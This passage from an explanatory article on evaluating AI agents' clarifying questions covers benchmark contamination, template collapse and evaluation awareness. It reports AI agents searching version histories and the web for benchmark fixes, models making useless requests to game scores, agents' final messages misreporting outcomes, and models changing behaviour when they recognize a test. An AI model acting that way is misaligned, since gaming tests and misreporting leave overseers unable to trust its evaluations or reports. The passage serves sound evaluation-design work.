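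Trinh and colleagues avoided Verified for this reason and used SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its makers chose code under strict open-source licenses, such as the GPL, to make developers less likely to train on it. OpenAI's audit found less memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

However, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Its AI-assisted review found that roughly 23% had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model that solves 80% of the tasks must have passed some of the broken ones, whether by luck, by remembering or looking up the answer, or by knowing the project's usual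 conventions.

This matters for HiL-Bench because a faulty source task can contain a gap that nobody registered. If a model asks about a requirement that the tests enforce but the registry omits, it would be told that its question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one strong model could usually solve when given all the registered answers, which should remove most such cases. But a model that has memorized the original solution would also pass that check, so the faulty task would stay in the benchmark.

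### Answers within reach during the test

An agent with access to a computer may be able to look up an answer instead of remembering it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, describes agents that searched a project's version history for the fix or downloaded the corrected code. The center replaced each project's history with a single entry and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the restrictions. Scale Labs had to change the tasks in *SWE Atlas* after models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 looked up fixes online and, in some cases, in the source files of software packages.

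Looking up solutions can change a ranking. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from version histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

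HiL-Bench also condenses each project's version history into a single entry. But its rule that a blocker's answer must not appear applies only to the files given to the agent, not to the original task on the internet or in the model's memory.

### Running the test with questions switched off

The most direct check is to see whether a model succeeds when it cannot ask anything:

1. Remove the question tool, and keep the same files, network access and step limit.
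2. Give the model as many attempts at each task as the leaderboard allows.
3. Compare the share of tasks it solves with the limit, which is 5% in HiL-Bench.
4. Set aside the tasks it solved, and report its normal score on the rest.
5. Repeat all this for every new model.

HiL-Bench applied the 5% limit during task selection, using models from early 2026. The leading models in December are newer and may know or infer more, so the original result does not cover them. The check also detects lookups if the agent has the same access as in the real test. It doesn't show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out, but either way the model did not need to ask.

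If attempts are independent, a model that passes 5% of single attempts will pass at least one of three about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A limit on the single-attempt pass rate is therefore much looser than it looks when the benchmark scores the best of three attempts.

A more serious weakness is that a model fails a HiL-Bench task if it lacks even one hidden value. If it has a 47% chance of already having each of four values, independently, it will have all four only 5% of the time (0.47⁴). It would still pass the contamination check despite having almost half the answers, and its questions about those would earn full credit.

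Designers can fix this by checking each value separately, having the model write down its best guess before the tool replies. HiL-Bench's hidden values are designed to be hard to guess, so even a few correct guesses would be strong evidence of memorization or leakage. The guesses should not affect the model's score, because a model trained to hide what it knows could guess wrong on purpose.

Even this would not reveal a model that remembers which sentence is missing from a task but not what it said. Such a model can recognize the task and ask for the missing sentence. The question is useful because the model needs the answer, but it does not show that the model can recognize missing information in an unfamiliar request.

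A 5% limit makes no sense for values because guessing works too well. In VISTA's survey test, population averages alone predicted 72.7% of a person's hidden answers. The check should instead compare a model that asks no questions with that baseline. If the model did clearly better, it would have some other information about those particular people.

### Changing the hidden value

Designers can also detect memorization by replacing the hidden detail with a new one. In the invented pit-stop task, they would change the limit from 25 seconds to 31, update the reference answer and the tool's stored reply, and run the model again. A model that doesn't ask and still uses 25 is relying on memory. The change also makes a formulaic question useful again, because the model could not have known the new limit without asking.

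The new value has to be as plausible as the old one, and everything that depends on it has to change. This is easy for a database query with one threshold but laborious for software, where a value may appear in several tests. It is also easy for questions about personal values if the user is simulated. The older person in the care example could put safety first in one version and independence first in another, with the same request and plans. A model that recommends carers at home both times without asking has either memorized the item or made an assumption about older people. Designers cannot do this with real people's survey answers, because the altered answers would no longer describe a real person.

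Replacing the value of a missing detail does not hide which detail is missing. To test whether a model has memorized which detail that is, designers could restore it and remove another that matters equally. A model that still asks about the restored detail is relying on its memory of the benchmark rather than on the request.

### Searching for copies

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. Testers can also prompt a model with the first half of the string and see whether it produces the rest. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that designers protect published datasets with passwords.

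The method depends on developers cooperating, and copies often lose the string. Someone who discusses a task in a blog post is unlikely to include the string. The method is even less useful for benchmarks made by deletion, because the original bug reports and code were online long before anyone added a string to the altered version.

An overlap search looks for long runs of words that a test item shares with the training data. Only the developer can run one for a closed model, and it misses paraphrases and translations. It also produces misleading matches when an item was made by deleting a sentence from a public task, because the item still shares most of its text with the original. For these items, developers should search for the deleted sentence instead. The model may know the hidden value if the training data contains that sentence next to the rest of the task, but the value may still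 be secret if the data contains only the incomplete text.

A contamination check that finds no match proves little, because a developer may have trained on practice tasks written to resemble the benchmark without copying its text.

### Writing new items

For the remaining check, designers test the new model and an older one on both the public items and new items, written by the same rules after the new model finished training. If only the new model does worse on the new items, it has probably learned something specific to the public ones. If both models do worse, the new items are probably harder.

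New items have to be built from new source tasks. If annotators delete details from another batch of old BIRD tasks, only the incomplete versions will be new. Regularly replacing HiL-Bench's heavily reviewed tasks would also be expensive, and a set of 100 would again be too small to reveal gaps under about 12 points. A routine fitted to the annotation rules would still work on every new batch, for the same reason that it works on private tasks.

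New test items for a benchmark about values require new people. The World Values Survey publishes its respondents' answers, so an agent with access to the data could identify a respondent and look up the answers it is supposed to predict. VISTA's sample had 5,652 people, and 13 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining group are enough to single out one of them (2¹³ = 8,192). These questions would have high information gain and lead to perfect predictions, but they would only serve to find the person's record. Designers could prevent this by recruiting new people and keeping their answers private until the test is over.

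## Tests of whether questions fit the case and answers are used

Private and new items show whether a score holds up on unfamiliar material, but not how the model achieved it. Designers can test whether a model chooses its questions for the person or follows a routine by shuffling the questions, reversing the answers, asking the model to predict a reply, or removing the useful questions. The published evidence comes from puzzles, image recognition and web tasks, so using any of these tests on questions about values goes beyond that evidence.

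### Matching questions to cases

If a model chooses its questions to suit each request, a reader who sees only a question should be able to work out which request it came from. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used this idea to detect template collapse in the reasoning that AI agents write before they act. They trained small open models on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, navigation and mathematics. If X is the input and Z the reasoning, the variety in the reasoning has two parts:

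H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The variety in a model's reasoning has two parts. The first depends on the input, and the second remains when the model sees the same input repeatedly. In template collapse, the first shrinks towards zero while the second stays high, so the reasoning looks varied but has little to do with the task. Developers who monitor only the second will miss the problem.

To estimate the first part, the researchers took a batch of inputs and the reasoning the model wrote for each. They then calculated how likely the model was to write each piece of reasoning in response to every input in the batch. A match is correct if the reasoning is most likely given the input it was written for. With 64 inputs, a fully collapsed model would get 1/64 right, or 1.56%.

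During training, matching accuracy fell before task success did, while outputs for the same input stayed highly varied. Across training runs, the best measure of input dependence had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of variety. In some runs, even almost perfectly formatted output depended little on the input.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, though, and one of the study's comparisons is an exception. When the researchers trained only on the best and worst attempts at each puzzle, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the measure of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A low value is therefore a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that a model has become worse.

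Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards. The reward then gives the update little direction, so the update mostly follows other parts of the training objective, which push the same way whatever the input. Training only on the quarter of puzzles with the most varied rewards led to 21.1% success, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the least varied rewards. A stock question that earns every attempt the same credit could lead to the same collapse.

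Designers could apply the test to questions by running a model on 64 items, shuffling the first question it asks about each, and having a separate language model match the questions to the requests. This also works for closed models, whose probabilities outsiders often can't calculate. Random matching would get one right on average, and four or more right only about 2% of the time.

The test measures how much a model's questions depend on the request, which a diversity score misses. A model that picks at random from eight stock questions has 3 bits of variety, none of which depends on the request. A model that asks one of four questions, always the right one for the case, has at most 2 bits, all of which depend on the request. A diversity score would favor the first model, so a model that rotates templates could pass a check like CLARITI's.

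However, the second model would also do badly on exact matching. If each of its four questions suits 16 of the 64 items, even a perfect matcher could only guess among those 16 and would be right 6.25% of the time. A better test would score whether the matcher finds the right group of items, which it would do 25% of the time by chance.

A template can also pass by copying a word from the request. "How exactly should I define 'quick'?" is easy to match to its item if only one request mentions something quick. Designers can prevent this by using items with identical requests but different options, like the two versions of the care request with and without the niece. A question then matches its item only if the model considered the options.

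A good first question may suit everybody, as VISTA's did, so a low score on opening questions isn't always a fault. The test is more informative on later questions, once people have given different answers.

### When the answer doesn't help

A question can fit the case and still achieve nothing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, studied this in agents that use a web browser. A language model played 44 invented people, including older adults and professionals with a deadline, across 74 tasks such as ordering food or hiring a freelancer. Each person rewrote the task in their own words, often leaving things out, and answered up to five questions. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

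The agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the person had left out, while 53% were about one the person had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably justified, because people often asked to review something before the agent sent it.

On tasks that involved finding information, agents asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases and met it in only 10 (30%). When the agents received the original instructions, they met the same requirements 61% of the time. With only 33 cases, the true rate could be about 17% to 47%, still well below 61%. On tasks that involved taking an action, such as sending a message, agents met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases.

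Agents ask more on harder tasks, so comparing all runs with questions to all runs without them would be misleading. On information tasks, agents asked questions 7.5% of the time when the original instructions had also led to failure, and 2.9% of the time when they had not. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same task. For four models, completion was higher in the runs with questions, and for five it was lower. The differences ranged from +16 percentage points for Kimi K3 to −50 for Grok 4.6, though the Grok figure is based on only five tasks. This comparison still isn't entirely fair, since an agent may ask more when a particular person's request is vague.

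An experiment with GPT-6 Astra avoids that problem. The researchers reran every task and required the agent to ask at least one question before acting. The share of rewritten requests that prompted a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the completion rate barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with their original, complete instructions, the completion rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five runs that had passed now failed because the simulated user added a constraint that wasn't in the task, such as a different year, and the agent followed it.

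The simulated user is partly responsible for agents' failures. In 78% of its answers, it added details that weren't in the task, and in 9% it contradicted the task. An agent that asks about a requirement and then fails to meet it may therefore have ignored a good answer, followed a bad one, or made a mistake while trying to use the answer.

### Changing the answer

To find out whether a model uses an answer, designers can replace it:

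1. Save the conversation at the point where the model asks its question.
2. Give the reply, let the model finish, and record its final action.
3. Return to the saved point, give the opposite reply, and record the action again.
4. Repeat both versions several times.
5. Check whether the action changed on items where it should, and stayed the same where it should not.

This test adapts contrast sets, a method that Wang and colleagues cite, in which designers change a test item slightly in a way that should change the correct answer. InfoPO's information reward also depends on how much a reply affects what the model does next, but it gives credit for a change in wording, whereas the result of this test depends only on the final action.

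Designers need to check what the agent did, not just its account. For example, a message that begins "Since you wanted someone close by" doesn't show that the agent arranged for someone nearby. In *PersonaCUABench*, the agent's final message misreported the outcome in 45% of the information-task runs that scored lower than with the original instructions.

The repeats are necessary because models vary from run to run. An agent that ignores the reply and picks one of two plans at random will choose different plans in half of the pairs, whether the two replies differ or are identical. Only a higher rate of change with different replies than with identical ones suggests that the agent used the answer.

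Some opposite replies are implausible given what the person has already said. If someone describes a fear of being alone and then asks to have nobody nearby, a careful assistant might question the reply instead of acting on it. The test would wrongly count this as ignoring the answer, so designers should choose questions for which both replies are plausible.

A model could also pass by uncritically obeying every reply, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done when the simulated user invented constraints. The test therefore needs some replies that shouldn't change the action. Designers can identify these for generated items, where they know the value of every option, but not for items that depend on real people's values.

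### Predicting the answer

In this test, which is proposed rather than established, the model forecasts the reply to its question before seeing it. The designers copy the conversation just after the model asks the question, and in the copy they ask the model for the probability of each possible reply. The original conversation continues without the forecast, so the forecast can't influence the model's behavior there. If a model's forecasts are confident and correct over many conversations, it is asking questions whose answers it can already predict.

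The table applies both tests to six invented dialogues, using the utilities from the first version of the care example. The starting plan is carers at home, except in the last two dialogues, where the assistant already favors the residential home.

| Dialogue | Question | Forecast | Reply | Action | Action after the opposite reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep your own routine, or have someone close by at all hours? | 50% close by | Close by | Residential home | Carers at home |
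| 2 | The same question | 50% close by | Close by | Carers at home | Carers at home |
| 3 | Do you want carers to treat you with respect? | 99% yes | Yes | Carers at home | Carers at home |
| 4 | Do you mind having paid strangers around? | 50% yes | Yes | Carers at home | Carers at home |
| 5 | The question from dialogue 1, after the person has mentioned a fear of being alone at night | 95% close by | Close by | Residential home | Carers at home |
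| 6 | Shall I sign the contract with the residential home? | 98% yes | Yes | Signs | Does not sign |

In dialogue 1, the assistant asks a question it doesn't know the answer to and acts on the reply. In dialogue 3, it already knows the answer and would do the same thing whatever the reply, so the question is only for show.

Dialogues 2 and 4 get the same results on both tests, with a forecast of 50% and an action that never changes. In dialogue 2, the assistant asked a good question but ignored the answer. It should have changed its action, because for someone who wants company close by, the residential home is worth 8 and carers at home only 3. In dialogue 4, the question was needless because carers at home are the better plan whatever the reply, and the assistant was right not to change its action. Designers can tell these cases apart only if they know which action is best after each reply.

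Dialogues 5 and 6 also look alike, with a confident forecast and an action that depends on the reply. They differ in how much harm a wrong guess would do. In dialogue 5, there is a 5% chance that the person would rather keep a routine. In that case, the residential home is worth 2 points to them and carers at home are worth 9, so choosing the residential home would lose 7 points. The question is worth 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, less than the burden of 0.5, so the assistant should have relied on what the person had already said. In dialogue 6, a "no" is even less likely, but signing the contract against the person's wishes could do so much harm that asking is still worthwhile.

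A confident forecast of the answer counts against a question only if such forecasts are usually right. If a model gives forecasts of 95% but is right only 60% of the time, it needed to ask, and its fault is overconfidence. Forecasts can also be accurate only because the model has learned the simulated user's habits. Comparing forecast accuracy for simulated and real users would show how much of the accuracy comes from those habits.

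A model could try to make its questions look useful by understating its confidence in the answers. Designers can discourage this by applying a penalty of −log₂ p to each forecast, where p is the probability the model gave to the reply it received. If a model's 95% confidence is well calibrated, reporting 95% incurs an average penalty of 0.29 bits, while reporting 50% incurs 1 bit. But this works only if the penalty outweighs whatever credit the model gets for asking.

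### Offering useless questions

A model that asks out of habit should keep asking even when none of the available questions can help. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. It tested 22 image-capable models with pictures that were too unclear to identify, such as an object hidden behind blocks. In the main version, the model chooses from a menu whether to name the object, say that it doesn't know, or request a change, such as moving the blocks.

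For the control, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with ones from other tasks, such as "rewind the video" for a drawing. They reported results for six older, fairly small models. Three made far fewer requests, with relative falls of 60%, 86% and 90%. The other three still chose requests often, and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B's share rose from 37% to 49%. De Min and colleagues conclude that these models were avoiding the answer "I do not know" rather than asking for help.

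The benchmark's normal score had favored these same models. The table pairs each of them with a related model that made far fewer requests once requests were no longer useful.

| Kept making useless requests | Accuracy | Mostly stopped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 27.1% | InternVL3-8B | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 24.8% | LLaVA-OV-7B | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 19.3% | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 4.5% |

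Making requests indiscriminately worked because the menu normally contained only useful requests. A public benchmark about values would have the same problem if almost any question led to helpful information.

Training with the same reward for a request as for a correct answer raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's requests from 0.4 to 15.1 per item. On one set of videos, its accuracy was 5.4%, compared with 55.6% when a request earned three-quarters as much as a correct answer. A generous reward doesn't always have this effect. With the equal reward, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B averaged 3.7 requests and 40.7% accuracy across all the tasks. Running the useless-request control before and after training would show whether a model had learned to seek help or only to make more requests.

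For questions about values, the useless options need to be harder to spot than "rewind the video". Designers could use questions that matter in other versions of the same case. For example, the menu could include the question about paid strangers in the version of the care request where carers at home are the best plan whatever the answer.

The menu must also include a good way to proceed. In *ProactiveBench*, saying "I do not know" ended the item as a failure, so trying an odd request wasn't clearly worse. A model that rejects every useless option on a menu might still ask a useless question when it writes its own, so this control works best alongside tests of ordinary conversation.

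### Models that recognize a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves much the same during testing as in ordinary use. But a request with an obvious gap, alongside a tool for asking the user, may look like a test of question-asking, and a model that recognizes this might ask more questions than it usually would.

Recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks models may detect evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. This concern is about tests of safety and alignment, not question-asking, and a model that detects a test may not change its behavior.

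The effect of evaluation awareness on behavior is less clear. Business Standard reports that Anthropic found models that recognized an evaluation and changed their behavior in some scenarios. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored high enough for evaluation awareness to suggest that it had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that the company says almost nothing about how much the behavior changed or in which direction. The direction matters for question-asking because a model might also ask fewer questions during a test if it expects credit for working independently.

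One check is to compare how often a model asks questions on the benchmark and in ordinary use, but the overall rates can mislead. Suppose half of a benchmark's requests need a question, compared with one in ten real requests. A model that asks on 90% of the requests that need a question and 5% of those that don't will ask on 47.5% of the benchmark and 13.5% of real requests, even though it behaves the same way in both settings. People who don't know where each request came from should therefore label which ones need a question, so that designers can compare the rates separately for requests that need one and requests that don't.

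A more direct check is to rerun opening messages from real conversations inside the benchmark, with the users' permission, so that only the setting changes. If the model asks a question on 30% of these messages in ordinary use and 60% in the benchmark, the setting is probably affecting its behavior. Designers can then remove features of the benchmark one at a time, such as the special tool for questions, to see which ones the model is responding to.

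Usually only the developer has enough real conversations for this check, and people may be unwilling to share the ones about illness, family or money, where questions about values matter most. Designers could instead recruit volunteers to bring real decisions to the model through its normal app, although people who know they are in a study may write their requests differently. In a related approach, Anthropic builds some of its safety test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. The company acknowledges that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, so the model could still recognize a realistic test.
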